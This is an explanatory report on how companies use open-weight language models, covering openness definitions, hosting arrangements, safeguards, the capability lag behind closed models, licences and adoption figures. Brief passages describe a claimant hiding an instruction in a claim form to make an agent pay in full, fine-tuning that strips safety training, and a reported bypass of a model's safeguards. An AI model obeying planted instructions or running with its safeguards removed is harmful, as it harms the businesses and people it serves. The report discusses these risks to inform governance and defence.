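# Open language models in enterprises and what they mean for safety governance

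## What is an open-weight language model, and how does a company use one?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, such as an answer, a summary, a label or a piece of code. An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, run and modify, usually without getting the data used to train it. The developer of a closed model does not release the weights, and customers can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is closed. DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is open-weight. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, a gap called the capability lag, but a company could reasonably use either kind for much of its office work. The choice affects who sees the company's data and who can alter or withdraw the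 model. It also affects who can notice when somebody uses the model to cause harm, which is a concern for governments.

### Weights, training and inference

The program contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes one number on. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the w's are the weights, b is a constant called the bias and f is a fixed function. The weights and biases together are the parameters, though most people call them all "weights". The program splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns them into numbers. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

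Training sets the weights automatically. The developer runs a passage through the network and measures how much probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more likely. The first and longest stage, pre-training, repeats this over a very large body of text. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on a smaller set of examples to change what the model does. Developers use it, along with rewards for good answers, to turn a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and declines certain requests.

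Inference means using the finished model. It does not change the weights, so a model that has sorted a million insurance claims is the same as it was before the first one, unless someone trains it again.

A company downloads a set of files full of numbers, called parameters, and a comparatively small program to run them. The largest version of DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up 865 gigabytes, or about half a byte per parameter (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026). It fits on a portable disk, but running it takes far more hardware than that, even though it uses only 49 billion parameters at a time (SiliconANGLE, *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series*, 2026). Small language models, commonly under about ten billion parameters, need only modest hardware. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task without retraining, while a task-specific model has been trained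 for one task or one narrow field. Either kind can be large or small.

### Why "open-weight" and "open source" differ

Most of these models are not open source, though companies and newspapers often use that term for all of them. Open-source software comes with the source code, from which anyone can rebuild the program. Weights are the end product of training, a file of billions of numbers with no record of how they were produced.

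The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that users be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lets developers withhold training data they cannot share, on the grounds that the data are not equivalent to source code because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from them.

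The Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects, grades releases instead of passing or failing them. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) sorts 17 components into three classes, each of which includes the one below:

- Class III, "Open Model": the architecture, the final parameters, a technical report, test results, and short documents describing the model and its data. A company can build a product on this and fine-tune it.
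- Class II, "Open Tooling Model": also the code for training, running and testing, and the test data. Now the company can check the developer's benchmark claims.
- Class I, "Open Science Model": also the training datasets, the code that prepared them and snapshots from the middle of training. An outsider can audit the whole process or reproduce a similar model.

Even Class III requires licences that allow any use, so weights released with usage restrictions do not qualify. The Open Source Initiative describes its own definition as a threshold within these classes. The definition requires training code but not the datasets, so the threshold must fall between Class II and Class I.

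Few well-known commercial models qualify as open source AI. A presentation from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European group that promotes open-source offices inside organisations, classifies OLMo as open source AI, but not Llama, Mixtral or Granite. It also counts BLOOM as open source, but Bengio and colleagues rank it one step less open because its licence restricts use.

Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) says that weights alone have immediate value because they free adopters from a single vendor. It also warns that the developer's undisclosed decisions become everyone else's defaults. The Initiative campaigns for open source and so has a stake in the argument, but the point is fair. If a model tends to treat claims in clumsy English as suspicious, an insurer with the weights can measure that tendency on its own claims, but it will struggle to find the cause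 without the data and code.

Open weights became a commercial matter only recently. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly, and that July Meta published a successor that most businesses could use. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which Bengio and colleagues describe as comparable to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. Its low price set off a stock market tremor, according to heise online's *AI Model DeepSeek v4*. That August, OpenAI published open weights for the first time since 2019. Several very large models followed in 2026. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April, and the Chinese delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, each with 1.6 trillion parameters according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. Moonshot AI, another Chinese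 developer, then released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. DeepSeek used the permissive MIT licence, while Kimi K3 has Moonshot's own licence, as ifeng's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026) reported.

### One task, four arrangements

Suppose an insurer receives 3,000 motor and household claims a day. Each is a form with a written account of what happened, and some include a doctor's letter. The insurer wants a model to read each claim and choose the right queue for it: pay at once, assign an adjuster, ask for missing documents, or refer to the fraud team. It can get such a model in at least four ways.

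| Arrangement | Who sees the claims | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off | Who can watch for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model by API | Insurer and developer | Developer | Developer, or a government through it | Developer and insurer |
| Open-weight model at a hosting provider | Insurer and host | Insurer, within what the host offers | Host, though the insurer can move | Host and insurer |
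| Self-hosted open-weight model | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Fine-tuned, self-hosted model | Insurer | Insurer, which has made its own version | Insurer | Insurer |

A company can use a closed model through an API, the interface through which its software sends requests to a model that someone else runs. An insurer's software, for example, might send each claim with an instruction and get back the name of a queue, so the text of the claim leaves the insurer's own systems. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs that may contain prompts and responses, and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Customers can apply to have their content excluded, but OpenAI has to approve the request. Even then, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to Zero Data Retention*, the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual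 review. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, but customers cannot move the resulting model off the developer's machines.

The off switch has already been used. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for every customer. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls* explained that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began to return in the first days of July. The damage to a firm like the insurer would probably have been small, because Fable 5 had gone on sale only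 that month and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The three-week outage would have been much worse for a firm that had built its work around the model for a year.

**An open-weight model at a hosting provider.** A cloud or inference company runs the downloaded weights, and the insurer pays for use. The claims still leave the insurer's premises, but they go to the host and not to the model's developer. AWS's *Data protection* describes the arrangement on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither prompts nor answers. The host may still inspect the data. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's classifiers score inputs and outputs for harmful content, possibly including those of models that customers have fine-tuned on the service. An earlier version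 of that page ruled out any human review, but a newer one says AWS may store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances. An insurer with medical letters in its claims should therefore read the current terms for the model it chooses. If the host drops the model or raises the price, the insurer can take the same weights to a competitor, which it could not do with a closed model.

A **self-hosted model** runs on hardware that the company owns or rents and controls. The claims stay with the insurer. The model changes only when the insurer changes it, which makes results easier to reproduce but means that staff must install any fixes. The developer cannot withdraw the model. No outsider monitors its use either, so if an employee uses the claims model to write phishing emails, only the insurer's own logs will show it, if it keeps any.

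An insurer might fine-tune a downloaded model by training it further on 20,000 old claims, each labeled with the queue where it finally ended up, until the model's answers match those labels. The original model is called the base model, and the modified version is a derivative. The insurer controls the derivative completely, including the choice of training examples. But traces of the training claims can remain in the weights, so the model file may need the same protection as the claims. The developer tested only the base model, and nobody but the insurer has tested the derivative.

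All four arrangements become riskier if the model does more than name a queue. An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, such as looking up a policy and issuing a payment. A claimant could hide an instruction in the claim form for the agent to pay in full. This is called agent hijacking, and the insurer has to guard against it wherever the model runs.

### Which safeguards come with the download

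Developers protect a model against misuse with model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights, the same numbers that produce all of the model's answers. For example, a developer can fine-tune the model to decline requests for help with a poison. System-level safeguards are added around the running model. They include filters that check requests and responses, monitoring for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and bans on accounts that break the rules.

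Someone who downloads the weights gets the model's safety training but not the developer's filters or account bans. A filter is a separate program on the developer's servers, and a ban only works on people who need an account. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Some developers ship a filter with the weights, which helps honest users avoid accidents and gives companies something to build on, but anyone who holds the weights can leave it off.

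Safeguards trained into a model are not secure either. Tampering means changing a released model so that its safeguards weaken or it gains harmful abilities, and Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken it unintentionally. Hosts can add their own filters, as Amazon does, so whether an open-weight model in commercial use is guarded depends on who runs it.

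The Fable 5 affair shows how system-level control helps a developer. After the US government acted on a report of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, Anthropic trained a better classifier and put it in front of the model before restoring access. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Every customer got the fix at once, without installing anything.

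### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot withdraw them afterwards. Websites such as Hugging Face, where most people download models, can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users. More determined users will find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. If the developer discovers a flaw and publishes a corrected version, each company decides whether to switch, and models derived from the old version keep the flaw.

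Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities that had alarmed the government in June. One of them was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a company that routinely publishes its models' weights. An order to Moonshot could have stopped the company's own service, but it could not have stopped other people from running copies of published weights on their own machines.

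This permanence is a large part of the appeal for the insurer, because nobody can take the model away from it. It is also a difficulty for the developer, who has to judge the danger of the model and every later derivative before release. The usual measure is marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

A developer can delay the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights by staging the release, giving access first to vetted testers, then through an API, and publishing the weights last. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk of misuse, and published the full weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. But the order of release alone is weak evidence of a developer's motive. Moonshot AI also offered Kimi K3 through an API first, in mid-July, and published the weights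 about eleven days later, but the reason given in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* was to settle technical details with the companies that would host the model.

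## How far behind closed models are open-weight ones, and will strong ones keep being released?

On broad collections of tests, the best open-weight models of 2026 have usually been three to seven months behind the best closed models on sale. On tests that developers could not prepare for, the lag is probably longer, perhaps eight months or more. This may not matter to the insurer, since sorting claims into four queues does not require the newest model. It matters more to a firm that wants an agent to write software for hours unattended. It also matters to governments, because the lag is roughly how long they have after a new ability appears in a closed product before anyone can download a model that has it.

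### How Epoch AI measures the lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, are also 8 points apart, at 150 and 158.

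Epoch calculated the four-month average lag by going through each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available, found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. Index scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these reruns, Epoch treated it as having caught up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the scores are uncertain enough that a two-point deficit may not count as being behind. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

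The 8-point gap fits the stricter rule better. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points take about 6.9 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). Four months of progress would be only 4.7 points, so the lenient rule allows a shortfall of about three points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch uses to illustrate an 8-point gap, came out eight and a half months apart. Six or seven months is therefore the better estimate of how much earlier closed models reached the scores that open-weight models had in early 2026. Four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the noise in the data.

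An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, from October 2025, was three months and 7 points. The newer figure of four months is little evidence that the lag grew, because the October estimate had a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and was calculated differently. It covered almost three years and averaged over score levels instead of days. That period included the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

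### Newer figures, and whether the gap is closing

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's work on the subject, has no overall estimate of the gap later than May's. It includes two narrower estimates from the autumn, which put open-weight models about seven months behind closed ones on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months behind on cyber ability.

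Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at five Epoch points on 1 September, or a little over four months at 14 points a year. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but the scores are Epoch's. Mozilla also fitted a lag of 4.4 months to data from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of task a model can finish half the time. For closed models, that task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can finish tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, roughly the difference between a seven-hour job and a twelve-hour one.

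The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, compared with lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so an estimate can shift by a month or two depending on whether it is made just before or just after a big release.

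Whether the gap is closing depends on the measure. On the same day in June 2026 that Raschka found a lag of three months, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on another Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the inference company Doubleword, doubted that projection. The average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months, and much of the improvement on the combined index had come from coding.

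Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, make a better case for convergence. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They find that this time has halved with each era, reaching 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agent era. Three eras are not many for a trend, though, and the time taken to match an era's first leading model is different from the lag behind the current leader. Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but by then Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Open-weight developers could match each breakthrough faster than the last and still stay equally far behind if closed developers also speed up. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had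 done so, releasing a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era.

### Public tests and private ones

All of these indexes depend on benchmarks, many of which are public. If benchmark questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model can partly memorize the answers. A developer can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises the score without any leak and without necessarily making the model better at anything else. Both can happen with closed models, but Epoch thinks open-weight developers train on such tasks more, and gives this as one reason why its estimate of the lag may be too short.

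An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026 compared the lag on public and private tests. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. The lag was about four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten on the eight private ones, whose questions are not published. Some of that difference may be an artefact. People who run private tests often use hosting providers to keep the questions away from the developer, and a provider can run an open-weight model slightly badly without anyone noticing. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. Both problems would make the private lag look too long, so eight to ten months is better treated as a high estimate.

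The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government unit that tests models, found that one of the strongest open-weight models was about six months behind closed ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. CAISI used a method from the statistics of school exams, which assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would succeed ten times out of eleven if it had 400 more points. In the spring, CAISI had used the same kind of combined measure to put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, as Digital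 Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

CAISI is a US agency and has an interest in how American and Chinese models compare. But it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai, and first checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores. It also wrote an unpublished programming test, PortBench, in which the model gets a working command-line tool and has to rebuild it in another programming language. Hidden test cases then check the result. The table compares results on PortBench with those on a well-known public programming test, and includes a similar pair of results from Amazon.

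| Test | Published? | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (CAISI's runs) | Yes | GLM-5.2: 75.3 | GPT-5.5: 81.0; Opus 4.8: 87.1 |
| PortBench (CAISI) | No | GLM-5.2: 41.7 | GPT-5.5: 78.0; Opus 4.8: 60.7 |
| DeepSWE (Amazon's runs) | Yes | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 77.9 | Opus 5.5: 71.3 |
| Amazon's own engineering tasks | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 58.6 | Opus 5.5: 85.3 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public SWE-Bench and by 36 on PortBench. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Contamination is a likely cause of the wider gap on PortBench, but probably not the only one. GPT-5.5 seems unusually good at this kind of work, since it beats Opus 4.8 by 17 points on PortBench but loses to it on SWE-Bench. GLM-5.2's deficit against Opus 4.8 grows much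 less, from 12 points to 19. Easier tests also hide differences between models, as on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, where every model scored 95 per cent or more.

The Amazon results are more striking because the models' ranking reverses between tests. According to Amazon (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 5.5 on the public DeepSWE test but loses to it by 27 points on tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon kept out of its training data. Amazon has a reason to prefer its own test, because Ergo scores 65.4 on it and beats every other open-weight model. But Ergo also trails Opus 5.5 by 20 points there, so Amazon presumably didn't design the test to make Ergo look good.

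Artificial Analysis has tried to address this problem by rebuilding its main index so that developers cannot train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. On 1 September, Mozilla found a three-point gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one on the old version. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores on the new version of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both the tests and the models had changed by then, so it is unclear how much of the 18-point gap comes from each change.

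People who use the models notice something similar. Kimi K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on the tests chosen by Cloutier and colleagues, yet their own firm still prefers Fable for daily work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic and has an obvious stake in that conclusion, but it is consistent with the private test results. A company choosing a model can cheaply avoid this debate by testing the candidates on its own past work, such as the insurer's old claims, which no developer has trained on.

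### The models that closed developers keep back

The public comparisons also leave out models that a closed developer has finished but not released, which Epoch gives as another reason its lag estimate may be too short. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. For Anthropic's Mythos model, they count only 114 days until the release of Fable, even assuming that training ended as early as mid-February. On that assumption, adding 114 days to a public lag of six months gives nearly ten months between a closed laboratory reaching some ability and the public being able to download a model that has it. The gap between the laboratories themselves is smaller, because Moonshot and Z.ai also need time to release a finished model.

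This makes no difference to the insurer, which cannot buy an unreleased model, but it could matter to a government. If closed developers told officials about dangerous abilities when they first saw them in internal tests, rather than at the product launch, officials would have several more months to prepare.

### Who publishes strong weights, and what they get from it

Training a leading model is expensive, and once its weights are published, anyone may use them without paying the developer, at least up to some limit. Developers who publish weights anyway do so for different reasons, some of which look more likely to last than others.

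Amazon and Nvidia sell computing power and chips, which become more useful when good models are free. Amazon rents out computers and designs its own chips. Moore's *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* reports that Amazon launched Ergo alongside new hardware for running it. Customers can run Ergo anywhere, but Amazon would like them to use its machines. The launch also gave American companies an alternative in case their government restricts Chinese models. Nvidia's chips run most open-weight models, including its rivals', so it gains when more companies run models themselves. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* reports that Nvidia plans to release another family of open-weight models.

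Alibaba also has a large cloud business, but it has been less consistent about releasing weights. During 2026 it kept some of its top Qwen models behind an API, then published the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model, and later released Qwen 4 only through its API.

Models are the core business of Z.ai and Moonshot. Both companies were little known at first, and few Western firms would have trusted them with their data. Publishing weights let customers try the models without that trust. The strategy has paid off for Z.ai in the stock market. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion, about nine times its value when it floated in January and some 600 times revenue. At that ratio, a good release is worth more to Z.ai for the publicity than for the sales. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes how Z.ai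 first offered GLM-5.3-Flash free under the name "Ox-Alpha" and let users spend days guessing who had made it. Mistral, in France, published the weights of its Large 4 model and pitched it to financial firms, which often have strict rules about where their data can go. Thinking Machines, a young American laboratory, presumably also wanted attention when it published a small model that scores the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B on the Artificial Analysis index.

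OpenAI has been more careful not to release open models that compete with its paid ones. It published gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The open model scores about 141 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scores 150, a gap of about eight months at the usual rate of progress.

DeepSeek's motives are the hardest to determine. According to Brand and Lambert, its move to the MIT licence with R1 led many other Chinese developers to adopt equally permissive terms in 2025. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and a popular free model would help create demand for those chips. That may be why DeepSeek publishes its models, but this is a guess.

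All of them benefit because following takes fewer resources than leading. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, although it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. If that is right, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about one eleventh of the computation. New versions do not always require a new pre-training run either. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same pre-trained network. In Z.ai's own tests, the DeepSWE score rose from 46.2 to 66.9 between the two releases, which were only about two months apart.

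### How much depends on distillation

One cheap way to follow stronger models is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The developer sends a strong model many tasks, saves the answers, preferably with the written reasoning that led to them, and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make small versions of large ones, but the big closed developers forbid competitors from doing it through their APIs.

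Tom's Hardware reports that distillation is widely believed to explain much of the Chinese developers' progress, though several of those developers deny it. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's uneven abilities. This is plausible because a model trained on another model's outputs should do best on the kinds of task those outputs cover. But heavy training for public benchmarks would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from uneven abilities which of the two happened.

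How much Chinese developers rely on distillation matters because closed developers can make it harder. Many closed developers already hide their models' full written reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences against mass copying in October 2026. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, says DeepSeek is struggling with such measures and projects that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. If the lag does grow that much, distillation probably contributed a lot to Chinese developers' progress. If it hardly changes over the next year, they were learning mostly from published research and their own experiments. Keeping a model internal is an even stronger defence than hiding its reasoning, because outsiders then have no answers to copy.

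### What could end the releases

The most immediate threat to the release of strong open-weight models is a shortage of chips. The US government has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese firms, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases as a result. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, will deliver about 2 petaflops at low precision, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running models. A shortage would delay Chinese models whether or not their developers released the weights, but it also gives a developer with few chips a reason to keep its best model closed and charge for access.

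Investors could push the same way. A company worth 600 times its revenue must eventually find much more revenue, and Z.ai plans a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money. Governments could also intervene, although Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Security worries have so far caused only short delays. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, for example, that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

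The clearest change so far is in the licences. When Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025, it used the MIT licence with one addition, a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name. Willison (2026) points out that the K3 licence no longer calls itself a modified MIT licence and goes further. Under the Kimi K3 License, anyone may use, modify and sell the model free of charge, with two main exceptions:

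- A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, meaning that it lets customers send their own requests to a model or fine-tune it, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. The limit applies to total revenue, not revenue from Kimi.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K3".

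The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore demand a share of the revenue from nearly any serious host, while most companies that run the model themselves pay nothing.

The licence exempts internal use from both conditions, but defines it narrowly as use that does not make the model's outputs available to third parties. If the insurer runs Kimi K3 itself and the model only sorts claims for employees, the exemption applies. If the model also writes letters to claimants, it probably does not. The insurer still would not need an agreement with Moonshot, because it is not selling access to a model. But if the claims service belongs to a product that earns more than $20 million a month, the insurer might have to show "Kimi K3" to its policyholders. A large insurer should ask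 a lawyer before it starts building.

Z.ai used the plain MIT licence up to GLM-5.2 and wrote its own for GLM-5.3. Brand and Lambert quote the new clause, which requires a Model as a Service business to pass "Z.AI's security review" before any commercial use if its revenue, with its affiliates', exceeds $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides the review's scope and method, within reason. The English text does not define "affiliates", though Chinese law defines the term used in the Chinese version. noze's *GLM-5.3* concludes that the licence works just like MIT for any European company of normal size, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is under MIT itself. The insurer could still be affected indirectly if it rents the model from a giant cloud company that fails or refuses the review.

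These terms are much milder than closing the weights, and they may help keep them open, because a developer that earns money from hosts has less reason to stop publishing. In practice, the terms also cannot restrict models already released under looser ones, such as GLM-5.2, which is still available under the MIT license.

Western developers have been moving the other way. Google and Meta both switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in 2026, though by late November Google had not published a new generation of its open-weight Gemma models since April. Strong open-weight models will probably keep being released for the next year or two, because so many companies with different interests now publish them that no single decision could stop the supply. It is less certain how close they will stay to closed models. Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure, so if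 the Chinese developers closed their best models, companies would at first be set back by about three months. After that, the lag behind closed models would depend largely on how much Amazon, Nvidia and the smaller Western laboratories were willing to spend on models they give away.

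## How many companies use open-weight models, and what does it cost to run one?

Published estimates of how much companies use open-weight models range from 11 per cent to 79 per cent. The low figure is the share of all model use that goes to open models, and the high one is the share of developers who use at least one, so both could be right. Many companies now use an open-weight model for something, but few large ones seem to use one for most of their AI work. Those that use one probably rent it more often than they run it themselves. Renting tends to be cheaper, because a company that runs its own model pays for the hardware even when it is idle.

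### What the percentages count

Suppose the insurer has five AI projects. The claims sorter uses an open-weight model and processes 90 million tokens a month. The other four use a closed model that costs ten times as much per token, and process 10 million tokens a month between them. Open-weight models then account for 20 per cent of the insurer's projects, 47 per cent of its spending (90 parts out of 190) and 90 per cent of its tokens. If a survey asks only whether the company uses open-weight models at all, the insurer will answer yes.

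The fifteen published figures in Keenable's *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share*, a machine-compiled table, range from 11 to 79 per cent and count different things. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 American decision-makers in late 2025 and put open models at 11 per cent of enterprise use, down from 19 per cent the year before. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to software in May 2026. They found that 79 per cent used an open model and 71 per cent used a closed one, with half using both. Databricks, which sells a platform for working with data and models, got 76 per cent in a count that ended in March 2024. It counted customers that had chosen at least one open model, often alongside closed ones.

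Adopting a model can also mean only trying it. In the Mozilla survey, 79 per cent of developers had adopted open models and 71 per cent had adopted closed ones. Of those who had adopted open models, 51 per cent had reached production, meaning a service that people use, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. If the production figures refer to the same type of model as the adoption figures, about 40 per cent of all the developers had an open model in production and about 45 per cent had a closed one, so open models would not lead in production use.

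### The surge on Vercel's gateway

The most dramatic numbers come from Vercel, an American company whose AI Gateway passes requests from customers' software to hundreds of models. Vercel can therefore count what customers do instead of asking them. The table combines two of Vercel's monthly reports, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), with later figures from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* and Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

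| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% (later revised to 13%) | under 4% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | over 71% | about 23% |

Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) also reports a single-day record of 62 per cent, on 22 August.

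The two columns differ so much because open-weight tokens are cheap. In August, open-weight models took 14 per cent of the money for 56 per cent of the tokens, and closed models took 86 per cent of the money for the other 44. That makes an average open-weight token about an eighth of the price of a closed one. (Vercel values every request at list price, so customers with discounts may have paid less.)

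A rise in tokens can also come from very few customers. DeepSeek went from under 1 per cent of the gateway's tokens in April to a quarter in July, and its cheapest model, V4 Flash, accounted for nearly a fifth of the total. Vercel found that most of the shift was in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants, where one popular app can use a very large number of tokens. The share of customers is therefore a more useful measure of how many ordinary companies use open-weight models. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had one in production, although these models had 29 per cent of the tokens.

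According to Vercel's notes on its method, its open-weight token shares for June and July counted only models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai served themselves. They left out requests to independent hosts, so the true open-weight share was higher. The customers who were counted sent their requests to the developer's own service, just as they would with a closed model. They got a low price and could later switch to another host, but they had no more control over their data than they would have had with a closed model.

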